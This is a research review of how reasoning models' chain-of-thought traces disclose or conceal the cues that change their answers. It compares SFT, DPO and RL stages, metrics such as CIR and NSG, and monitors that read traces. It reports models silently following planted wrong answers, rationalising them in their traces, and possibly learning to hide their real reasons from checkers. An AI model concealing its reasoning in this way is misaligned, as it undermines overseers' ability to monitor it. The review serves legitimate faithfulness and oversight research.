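| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | Reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking text only | Not stated | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% |

The two R1 models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so they learned to reason by imitation. MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were trained with reinforcement learning, but Basu and Chakraborty classify them as general-purpose. With the labels corrected, necessity on sentiment ranges from 0.3% to 88.3% among models trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI models have both the lowest and the highest scores. The distilled models fall in between. Grok-4's label is also uncertain, because Basu and Chakraborty inferred it from the model's behaviour.

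The argument therefore rests mostly on o4-mini, whose sentiment figures look wrong. The task has only two answers, positive and negative. In the sufficiency test, o4-mini saw the whole review and one step of its reasoning, yet it repeated its original answer just 1.6% of the time. Random guessing would have matched that answer about half the time. Most likely, many replies were empty or unreadable. If the scoring program counted these as different answers, they would raise necessity and lower sufficiency. Shuffling the steps also changed o4-mini's answer 91% of the time, which fits this explanation.

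Other results in the data show signs of this problem. When Basu and Chakraborty asked for an immediate answer in three formats, Kimi-K2.5 got 0% of the sentiment questions right and MiniMax-M2.5 got 0–1%. Guessing would get about half of them right, but Basu and Chakraborty take the scores to mean that the models can't answer without reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty also don't say whether the steps they removed came from o4-mini's own trace or from the explanation in its visible reply. If they came from the reply, the test measured text that o4-mini wrote after it finished reasoning.

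The maths results are easier to believe because a model rarely guesses the right number, but they don't show an effect specific to reinforcement learning. The two distilled models and Nemotron-Ultra did slightly better than o4-mini, although Nemotron-Ultra got only 43% of the problems right. Six small open models averaged 55%.

### Disclosure in finished models

Young measured disclosure instead of influence. The 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the cue in each case. The share of traces judged to rely on it, the disclosure rate, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

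Young concludes that training matters more than size, which accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models. But all 12 models had some reinforcement learning, and they also differ in their base models and data, so the results can't show what reinforcement learning contributed. Models trained this way can still differ by 50 percentage points.

The figures also depend heavily on the judge. Young scored the same traces with a second method, which searched for keywords and then asked three other models about the unclear cases. For the professor cue, this method gave a disclosure rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Sonnet was the judge. Presumably nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Young calls the ranking of models stable across the two methods, yet Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by one method and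 first by the other.

Chua and Evans made a better-controlled comparison, because DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a base model. They looked only at questions on which a cue changed the answer, and measured how often the trace described the cue as the reason for the change. With the professor cue, R1's traces did this 59% of the time and V3's did 7% of the time. Reasoning models from Qwen and Google reached 47% and 68%, while the best chat model they tested reached 13%.

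R1's disclosure rate fell to 34% when the cue was a long argument for one option, and to 25% when it was a black square next to an option. When the user asked "Are you sure?", every model's disclosure rate was close to zero. The reasoning models' traces were two to five times as long as the chat models', so they might have mentioned more cues just because they were longer. Chua and Evans checked this with a score that penalises false claims of influence, and the reasoning models still did better. Telling the chat models to include all relevant factors did not help them significantly.

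This is fairly strong evidence that R1's training as a whole made it disclose more than V3. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on written reasoning. A version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek distilled from R1 credited the professor 48% of the time, although the original Llama almost never did. A model can evidently learn the habit by imitation, but this doesn't show how R1 acquired it. Running the same test on R1-Zero would help to answer that, because DeepSeek trained it from the base model without any written examples.

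V3's training may also have suppressed disclosure. To test this, Chua and Evans sampled pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response in each pair credited the cue. They had GPT-4o rate how well each response followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that omitted the cue scored higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. A program that checked only the answer would have scored both responses equally. Choosing the shorter response would also have favoured the one that omitted the cue, 69% to 82% of the time.

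This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that companies use. But it suggests that part of R1's advantage over V3 comes from avoiding a pressure to omit cues, rather than from anything that rewarding correct answers adds.

### Following disclosure through training

Measuring the same model at several points in its training removes most of these problems. Xiong and colleagues describe two 2025 papers that did this, one by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and one by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. In both, traces became more informative early in reinforcement learning, but the improvement later levelled off or reversed.

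Xiong's group looked at when this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Both models had already learned by imitation to write long traces. At intervals, the researchers added cues to test questions and had another model read the traces to judge whether the cue had changed the answer. They scored each checkpoint by multiplying the share of real effects detected by the share of non-effects recognised, which gives the square of Hase and Potts's measure. For example, detecting 80% of real effects and recognising 75% of non-effects gives a score of 0.60. The table shows average gains for the two models on science, code and general questions.

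| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Xiong's group calculated these gains in a way that exaggerates the early improvement. They compared the starting model with its best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so random variation between checkpoints would produce a gain even if nothing had changed. They then measured later progress from that peak, which makes it look smaller. The differences between types of data are more informative because the same bias affects every row.

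Instruction-following data consists of requests with constraints that a program can check. Training on it helped even after 600 steps on everything else. Another 600 steps on instruction following brought Qwen3-4B's best score to 0.64, compared with 0.54 for training without such data. Better reasoning doesn't explain the gain, since training on instruction following alone substantially lowered the smaller model's accuracy on other tasks.

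These gains seem to have little to do with greater reliance on the trace. Checkpoints with less varied responses usually scored higher, with a correlation of −0.82 between variety and score for the smaller model on medical questions. Scores also tended to rise as the trace and the answer both attended more to the question, and to fall as the answer attended more to the trace. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but under the dependence view, scores should have risen as the answer attended more to the trace.

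Xiong and colleagues point out that this could give a false sense of security. Their cues are part of the question, so a model that refers to the question more often will tend to mention the cues more often, whether or not its reasoning leads to its answer. A model whose answers vary less may also be easier to judge, because fewer answers change by chance.

One result complicates Chua and Evans's suggestion that pressure to be brief leads models to omit cues. When Xiong's group trained the smaller model on maths, raising the response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered its average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although its accuracy improved slightly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the suggestion, because the result comes from a single small model and a limit on length may work differently from a reward for brevity.

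### When the reward depends on the trace

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of influence. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 40 tasks, including geometry, logic puzzles and matrix operations. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model with no previous training of this kind. They measured two properties of its traces before and after training.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a finer version of Lanham's truncation test. The researchers cut a trace of $T$ tokens after each token $k$ and record $p_k$, the probability that the model then gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace:

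$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.25 throughout the first half of the trace and 1 throughout the second. With natural logarithms, each token in the first half contributes about 0.38 and each token in the second contributes zero, so CIR is about 0.19. If the probability is 1 from the start, CIR is zero.

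Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace $t$, which leaves $t'$. They then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, for an answer twice, with and without the question $q$. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(q, t') = \text{answer}(t')\big]$$

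SR applies to the whole trace, so a high score is a good sign, unlike a high sufficiency score in Basu and Chakraborty's test, which applies to a single step. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is lenient, because a trace can score 1 even with some steps missing.

During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both counts are close to half, so rewarding correct answers did not reliably tie the answer to the trace or loosen it. Tasks that began with low scores usually ended with them. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote the trace.

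The model learned to write different kinds of traces for different tasks. On geometry problems, it wrote out slopes and line equations and calculated where the lines crossed, and both scores rose. On a task that involved flipping and cropping a matrix, it became more accurate, but its traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, it did about as well as it had with a trace, averaging five percentage points better. On the remaining tasks, it did 18 points worse. So the answer became or stayed dependent on the trace mainly on tasks where the trace helped the model earn its reward.

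The scoring formula in DeepSeek's method explains why. Suppose half of a group of responses contain useful working and half don't. If $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the accuracies of the two halves and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average training scores of the two halves differ by

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{\sigma}$$

In the earlier example, with accuracies of 75% and 25%, the difference was 1.0. But training can also teach the model to answer directly. If accuracy without the working rises to 70%, the difference falls to about 0.11, and training does little to preserve the working. Likewise, if a model always writes out its working but sometimes ignores it, training favours using the working only while that produces more correct answers than ignoring it.

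This also explains why reinforcement learning can make models follow cues without disclosing them. If a cue gives away the rewarded answer, the model gets no extra reward for describing the cue. Llama behaved this way when Turpin's group rewarded it for following cues but had not first trained it to disclose them.

### The same pattern in models that read images

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It calls a response faithful if the conclusion of its trace matches its final answer. This is not one of the usual three measures, but a mismatch suggests that the trace didn't determine the answer. A match is much weaker evidence that it did, because a post-hoc trace would match too.

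Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count objects and judge spatial relations, basing nearly all of the reward on the final answer. During training, accuracy rose but traces and answers generally agreed less often. Adding geometry problems, where written reasoning might matter more, improved accuracy but did not prevent the decline in agreement. They warn that results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than between runs trained on different data.

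The researchers took five models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and replaced their reasoning with a stock sentence. Across five sets of questions, this never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points, and raised it in about half of the cases. The models' answers therefore depended little on their traces. By Yu's account, rewarding correct answers should do little to preserve the connection between trace and answer in such models.

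However, a close connection between trace and answer isn't always desirable. When Zhao's group started the trace with a false statement about the image, the models that most often still answered correctly were also the ones whose traces most often contradicted their answers, because their correct answers didn't follow from the trace.

Four commercial reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, contradicted themselves much less often and were harder to mislead. Zhao and colleagues couldn't insert text into these models' traces and had to instruct them to begin with the false statement, so the test was slightly different for the two groups. Still, the result suggests that models trained to reason don't inevitably produce traces that contradict their answers.

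### Starting with a few examples

The control experiment by Yu's group does not explain why the trace was unnecessary on some tasks. The tasks may not have required one, or the model may never have found a useful way to write one. To find out, the group picked eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a few traces from o3-mini, which they had asked to explain each solution as if to a student. They left the final answers out of the fine-tuning data, so the model learned a way of reasoning and not the answers.

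| Example traces before reinforcement learning | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. So a useful trace was possible on these tasks, but the model had not found it through reinforcement learning alone. Both scores kept rising during the reinforcement learning that followed. This is good evidence for the view of Yu's group that imitation can supply useful reasoning and reward can then strengthen its connection to the answer.

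It also means that whether a model "needs" a trace depends on the model's ability as well as the task. If a model can't yet write helpful steps, writing steps doesn't improve its answers, and rewarding correct answers alone does little to make it start using the steps.

### Rewarding the connection itself

Developers can also add a reward for the property they want. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer:

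$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \text{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \text{SR}$$

Both scores improved, and accuracy remained about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could exploit either reward, raising CIR by putting off any sign of its answer until the end of the trace, or SR by copying the question into the trace. Yu's group checked for copying by removing paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved. Training on one score also generally raised the other, which would be surprising if the model had only learned to exploit the score it was trained on.

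Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding the model when removing a step changes its answer. They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 maths problems and report a higher average reward than with other methods. They did not measure whether removing a step changed the answer after training, so it isn't clear that training made the answers depend more on the steps.

Another option is to reward the quality of each step. In *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a checker decides whether each step uses the evidence needed to answer the question. Unsupported steps get less credit when the answer is right, and supported steps get less blame when it is wrong. This raised the share of supported steps by 31.1% on the kinds of question used in training. But the documents can support a step that had no influence on the answer, so this is not evidence of faithfulness in any of the three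 senses. Baker and colleagues (2025) also warn that if rewards depend on a trace's content, a model may learn to write traces that satisfy a checker while hiding its real reasons.

Zhao's group gave credit for a correct answer only if it agreed with the trace, which kept the two consistent. A different problem arose when they combined this reward with training questions that sometimes came with a caption or the opening of a trace. The added text was correct in some cases and misleading in others, to teach the model to judge such text against the image. The model could easily earn the full reward by following the correct captions and openings, and it learned to do that instead of learning to tell good reasoning from bad.

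## One model family followed through its training

The public Olmo 3 checkpoints are the best available way to separate the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so researchers can ask every checkpoint the same questions and see after which stage the traces change.

This is a natural experiment. The stages always come in the same order and each uses different data, so the checkpoints can show what RLVR did to a model that had already been through SFT and DPO, but not how it would have affected a different starting model.

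Three groups have tested these checkpoints and got different results. One found that traces disclosed a cue most often after SFT. Another found that explanations became more useful for prediction throughout post-training. The third found that a score for coherence and influence fell.

### Disclosure

Dhoot and colleagues compared eleven finished models in their main experiment and also tested four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and kept the 100 hardest of the questions that all four checkpoints got right at least half the time. They then added a block of metadata containing a wrong answer and details such as a success rate of 0.73.

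Each checkpoint answered each question 20 times. When an answer matched the cue, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the trace referred to the supplied answer or relied on it. The concealment rates below are corrected for answers that would have matched the cue by chance.

| Checkpoint | Follow rate | Concealment rate | Concealing traces that still named the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11% | 78% | Not reported |
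| SFT | 19% | 43% | 48% |
| DPO | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| RLVR | 10% | 51% | 76% |

After SFT, the model followed the cue most often, but its traces were also the most open about it. In one trace, it calculated that the answer was C, mentioned that the metadata listed B, and chose B, though it wrote that it wasn't sure why. After DPO, it was more likely to rework the problem until it got the cued answer. In a blog post about the same experiment, Dhoot estimates that 42% of the DPO traces silently changed a step, such as a constant or a minus sign, and that 63% reinterpreted the question. Some did both. These figures are rough because Claude classified the traces.

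The rise in concealment after DPO fits Chua and Evans's suggestion that preference training teaches models to leave cues out. They also suspected that pressure to be brief contributes, and Mayne and colleagues report that Olmo's DPO stage included measures to shorten the model's outputs.

However, the concealment rate is a share of the answers that followed the cue, and there were fewer of those after DPO. The model silently followed the cue in about 8% of all responses after SFT and about 9% after DPO (the product of the table's first two columns). Responses that openly followed it fell from about 11% to 6%. So DPO may mostly have reduced how often the model followed the cue openly, without making silent following much more common. A monitor reading the traces would have missed about as many cases before DPO as after it.

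RLVR did not significantly change the concealment rate, but about three quarters of the traces that counted as concealing after RLVR still mentioned the metadata (last column of the table). Many of them cited the success rate instead of the supplied answer, for example using a 73% success rate as support for a certain option. A reader of such a trace would at least learn that the metadata had played a part.

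If only traces that never name the metadata count as concealing, the concealment rate is about 22% after SFT, 25% after DPO and 12% after RLVR. By that looser standard, the final model conceals least often. The judge may also have misclassified some of the disputed traces, since its instructions were to count a mention of the metadata as a reference to the cue.

Dhoot repeated the experiment on 60 GPQA questions with ten samples each and found a similar but noisier pattern. The follow rate again peaked after SFT, and concealment again rose after DPO.

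### Why the pretrained model is a poor starting point

The largest change in the table is the drop in concealment between pretraining and SFT, but it is weak evidence about whether SFT improves disclosure, because the prompt changed along with the weights. The pretrained model had never learned to respond to instructions, so Dhoot and colleagues formatted its prompt as a document of worked exam solutions, with three solved examples. This raised the share of responses with a readable answer from about 55% to over 99%.

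Most of the apparent concealment came from formatting. Dhoot sorted the pretrained model's concealing responses into three kinds:

- In 6%, the model gave the cued letter with no trace at all.
- In 9%, it gave the answer first and wrote the reasoning afterwards.
- In 85%, it rambled for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, without discussing the metadata.

The pretrained model also followed the cue only about four percentage points more often than chance. The cue therefore did not influence most of its cued answers, so there was no influence for their traces to disclose. Dhoot and colleagues treat this checkpoint as weak evidence and base no claim on it.

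### Answering with and without a trace

Dhoot and colleagues also forced each checkpoint to answer immediately. The table shows how much more often the model gave the cued answer with the cue than without it, in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | With a trace | Immediate answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4 | 11 | −8 |
| SFT | 19 | 30 | −11 |
| DPO | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| RLVR | 7 | 19 | −13 |

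(Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

Writing a trace made the model significantly less likely to follow the cue at every stage except DPO. At least some answers must have changed, which is some evidence that the trace influenced them. Dhoot interprets the DPO result as the model using its trace to justify the cued answer instead of catching the error.

The figures only weakly support that interpretation. The two-point increase is not significant, and with a trace the DPO model followed the cue less than the SFT model did. The DPO model differs in how rarely it followed the cue when it answered immediately, which left less for its trace to correct. The examples of reworked calculations show that some traces rationalised the cue, but not that those traces caused the model to follow it.

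The immediate answers may also be unreliable. In the group's experiments with harder cues, the finished Olmo model often failed to answer within its token limit when it had to respond without a trace. Some of the differences in the table could come from how well each checkpoint handles this unfamiliar request.

### Predictive value

Mayne and colleagues put the Olmo checkpoints through their prediction test. Its questions mostly came from real records, such as those of patients or employees, and each related question was another record that differed in at most two features. Five observer models made the predictions. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in their accuracy that the explanations achieved:

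$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. NSG is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the explanations close, which here is about 36%. An NSG of zero means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means that they misled the observers.

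In Olmo 3, NSG stayed flat or fell during pretraining and then rose through post-training, in both the 7B and 32B models. Among the 32B Think models, Olmo 3.1, which had an extra round of reinforcement learning, scored highest at 34.3%, close to the best of the 18 finished models tested. Mayne and colleagues take the trend as a sign that post-training may make explanations more faithful.

The result mainly concerns explanations written for a user rather than traces. The model gave its explanation either before or after its answer, in random order. For the Qwen 3 family, where the researchers could compare the two, traces were consistently less useful to observers than explanations. The traces were also more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant information harder to find.

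A higher NSG could also come from more consistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this capped Qwen3-32B's NSG at about 78%. Xiong's group found that reinforcement learning made responses less varied, so later Olmo checkpoints might score higher partly for this reason.

Normalisation can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations improved predictions by 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 7.8, but Flash had the higher NSG because observers could already predict its answers better than Pro's without an explanation.

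Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing whether people's explanations contain anything that an outsider couldn't supply. Mayne and colleagues ran a version of this test on five other model families, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the three largest Qwen 3 models, NSG fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%, and the drop was similarly small in the other families.

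The models' explanations do seem to contain some information about the models themselves that other models can't supply, but most of the predictive value came from reasons that another model could also give. Olmo's rise could therefore mean that later checkpoints write better explanations in general, but describe their own computation about as accurately as before. The researchers did not run this comparison on Olmo.

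The Olmo results also show that it is risky to generalize about "the effect of SFT", because the content of the training examples evidently mattered. All the models first went through SFT on data that included long traces. The Instruct models then went through a second round of SFT on examples without extended reasoning, and their NSG dropped below that of the checkpoint they started from.

### Coherence and influence

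Han and colleagues compare a model's normal output, $o$, with its output after they insert a flawed argument at the start of its trace, $o'$. The score for a question is

$$\text{RF}(o, o') = \chi(o) \times \chi(o') \times \kappa(o, o')$$

Each term is 0 or 1. The two $\chi$ terms indicate whether each output is coherent, and $\kappa$ indicates whether the inserted argument influences the model's own reasoning or its answer.

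Suppose a model normally answers 12, and the inserted argument contains an arithmetic mistake that leads to 15. If the model continues from the mistake and answers 15, it scores 1. If its reasoning reaches 15 but it then answers 12 without explaining the change, it scores 0 because the output is incoherent. If it points out the mistake and answers 12, it also scores 0 because the argument had no influence.

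The researchers could use only questions where the inserted argument opposed the model's own conclusion. They call the share of such questions "coverage". The table shows their results for Olmo-3-7B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B.

| Training | Olmo-3-7B: score | Olmo-3-7B: coverage | MiMo-7B: score | MiMo-7B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.87% | 42% | 59.33% | 69% |
| SFT only | 61.38% | 70% | 60.05% | 74% |
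| RL only | Not reported | Not reported | 58.74% | 54% |
| SFT and RL | 50.93% | 73% | 46.32% | 72% |

These results are Han and colleagues' main evidence for the free-trace view. The drops from SFT to the last row are large (10 and 14 points), and coverage barely changed. The comparison with Olmo's base model is much weaker evidence, because that model's score covers a far smaller share of the questions.

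Reinforcement learning applied directly to MiMo's base model lowered the score by less than a point, and the large drop appeared only in the model that had SFT first. This also fits poorly with the idea that rewarding correct answers is enough to weaken the connection between trace and answer. Coverage fell as well, so this comparison is uncertain too.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the drop in Olmo?

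Han and colleagues label the last Olmo model "SFT+RL" without saying which checkpoint they used. They describe using publicly available variants, which suggests they tested the released model. If so, the 10-point drop would be the combined effect of DPO and RLVR, because the released model was trained with both.

The 32B model's concealment rate rose at the DPO stage and hardly changed afterward. The 7B model's score could have dropped at the same stage, and testing its DPO checkpoint would show whether it did. The MiMo comparison is better evidence about reinforcement learning if no other training stage came between SFT and RL, as its label suggests.

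### What the lower score means

The types of failure help distinguish incoherence from a better ability to reject bad arguments. Han and colleagues report them for the two MiMo models trained with reinforcement learning. The percentages below combine each model's failure rate with the share of its failures of each type.

| MiMo-7B | Failed in total | Inserted argument had no influence | Other failures, mostly incoherence |
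|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 41% | 16% | 25% |
| SFT and RL | 54% | 37% | 16% |

The model with both kinds of training was incoherent less often than the RL-only model, and it scored lower only because the inserted argument more often failed to influence it. The paper suggests that in those cases the reasoning may have shifted without the answer following, but under its formula a shift in the reasoning alone counts as influence, so neither the reasoning nor the answer had moved. The types of failure add up to 100%, so the paper seems to count each failure under only one type. If so, these outputs were otherwise coherent, which means the model had explicitly identified the flaw before returning to its original position.

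The results by subject are consistent with this. On maths, where a mistake can be easy to demonstrate, the model with both kinds of training scored 7% and the RL-only model scored 34%. On legal questions, the model with both did better, scoring 86% against the RL-only model's 78%.

The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the SFT-only model, which failed 40% of the time. If fewer than about 23 of those 40 percentage points were cases of no influence, the later reinforcement learning made MiMo more coherent, even though its score fell. The paper doesn't give a breakdown for the Olmo checkpoints either, so it isn't clear how much of Olmo's drop has the same explanation.

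Han and colleagues offer further evidence that rewards don't account for coherence. They scored outputs from four models distilled from R1, using a reward for writing in steps from Open-R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek's method. On average, incoherent outputs scored slightly higher than coherent ones (0.67 against 0.63). But coherent outputs scored higher in two of the four models, and none of the four had learned to reason from this reward. The result shows that this reward doesn't favour coherence, but not that reinforcement learning damages it.

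### How far the results conflict

| | Dhoot and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 model size | 32B | 7B and 32B | 7B |
| Text tested | Trace | Explanation for the user | Trace, any explanation, and answer |
| Task | Exam questions with a wrong answer in the metadata | Predictions from personal records, and moral dilemmas | Seven tasks, including code, maths and law |
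| Property measured | Disclosure | Predictive value | Coherence and influence |
| From SFT to the final model | Concealment rose from 43% to 51% | Rose, to 34.3% in the 32B model | Fell from 61.38% to 50.93% |

The three groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. No two groups tested the same text on the same questions, and Dhoot's and Han's groups used models of different sizes. The opposite trends could come from the choice of measure, as the separate-measures view would predict, but they could equally come from these other differences.

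A single change, the model becoming harder to sway, could also explain much of the pattern. Between SFT and the end of training, the 32B model became about half as likely to follow a planted answer. If the 7B model changed in the same way, it would reject more of the flawed arguments that Han's group inserted, and its score would fall. A model with more settled answers would also be easier to predict, which could raise NSG. Two of the three trends would then partly reflect how the model answers, and would be weaker evidence about whether its traces are faithful. This is speculative, because nobody has measured all of these things on the same checkpoints.

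These results don't adequately support either of the main views about reinforcement learning. The cautious version of the dependence view implies that RLVR should increase disclosure, but in Olmo it did so only under the looser definition. The free-trace view implies that RLVR should weaken the connection between trace and answer. The evidence for that in Olmo is a score that falls when a model corrects a mistake, and the model tested had probably also been trained with DPO.

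## Whether the task matters more than the elicitation

The Olmo 3 experiments compared stages of training on the same questions. Changing the task for a single model can make a bigger difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe (a small classifier) to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the trace. A second model read the same partial trace and judged whether the trace had indicated an answer yet. The researchers then measured the difference in how fast the two accuracies rose over the trace, where 0 means they rose at the same rate.

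For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, where most questions test recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. On one MMLU question, the probe's confidence in R1's answer was over 90% from the start, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

A probe may predict an answer before the model has settled on it, as Cox and colleagues acknowledged about their own method. But when Boppana's group cut R1's trace short and made the model answer, the contrast between the two sets of questions was just as large.

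### How much a model can do without writing

The task view explains this contrast with the necessity argument: if a computation has too many sequential steps for one pass through the model, some of it has to go through the trace. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the limit. They count the simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that can happen one after another before the model writes its next token. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, reading a text of $T$ tokens, this is at most

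$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations, because a model can sum a long list by adding many pairs at the same time. At the maximum length, the bound is 4,490, compared with 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so 27 times the parameters gives only about 2.6 times the depth. A model that fed its activations back into itself instead of written tokens could do far longer computations without writing them out, and the argument would no longer support relying on the trace.

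Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) say in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning don't change a model's opaque serial depth. They found that this depth has grown slowly in open models, and they cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4. Elicitation therefore can't raise this limit, but it can affect which computations a model has learned to fit within it.

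The bound doesn't identify those problems, so researchers have to find them by measurement. Dhoot and colleagues define necessity as accuracy with a trace minus accuracy without one. A model that scores 95% with a trace and 30% without it has a necessity of 0.65. Basu and Chakraborty use the same word for the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, which is better called step necessity. The two measures can differ widely. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a trace raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on maths problems by 94 points, but removing a step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Some of the 94 points may reflect how poorly Kimi handles requests for an immediate answer. A finished trace also often repeats its results, so removing one step may not change the answer.

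### Cues that take work to decode

Emmons and colleagues tested the necessity argument on Google's Gemini models in 2025, using GPQA questions and two kinds of cue. The simple cue gave a wrong answer in the metadata. The complex cue gave a rule for finding a wrong answer, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4". With the letters numbered from A = 0, this is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. The models often followed simple cues without saying so. Complex cues made them only slightly more likely to choose the cued answer, and when they did follow one, they usually did the arithmetic in the trace.

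Dhoot and colleagues repeated this in October 2026 with eleven models from six families. They tested each model on 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This filter matters because a model is more likely to follow a cue when it can't answer the question. Without the filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex cues about twice as often.

With simple cues, all eleven models silently gave the cued answer more often than the no-cue baseline. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, the excess fell to about zero for most models. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B kept an excess of about 5 points, and Qwen3.5-122B kept 17, though its complex cue was different. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues often, but almost always openly. Complexity made little difference for gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron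 3 and Olmo 3, because they had rarely followed simple cues silently.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Gemini. The cause is less clear. Models might be unable to decode the cue silently, or they might be less inclined to use it once they have worked it out in the trace. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't separate these explanations. When they asked the models to decode the cues, nearly every model could do so with a trace, so inability can't explain why models seldom followed complex cues openly.

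Hard questions and hard cues have different effects. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models disclosed cues less often, on average, when questions were harder, and Xiong and colleagues found the same. This is perhaps because a model can follow an easy cue instead of working through a hard question.

### The working and the reason for it

The two cues also had different tests for disclosure. With a simple cue, the judge model checked whether the trace referred to the supplied answer or relied on it. With a complex cue, it checked only whether the trace carried out the computation. A trace could pass the second test without explaining why the computation was there, and the first test has no equivalent way to pass. Some of the improvement with complex cues could come from this difference in tests.

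METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) shows how much the task can matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave two Claude models and a Qwen model maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to brainteasers hidden in emails. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without a reasoning trace.

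METR examined 21,272 traces in which the model needed to write in order to decode the clue. Only three plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue. But when the judge checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, the models failed fairly often, even on complex clues. In METR's illustration, a model could write that "multiply 8 and 2" came to it in a dream and still show every step to the clued answer. The necessity argument implies that the trace will include the multiplication, but not that it will correctly attribute the instruction to the clue.

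A detector that saw the problem and the trace, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, with false alarms in 3.8% of the others. It did about as well on clues that models could decode silently, so its success can't depend entirely on models needing to write out the decoding. It probably also picked up on correct answers to problems that the trace hadn't really solved. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and concedes that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

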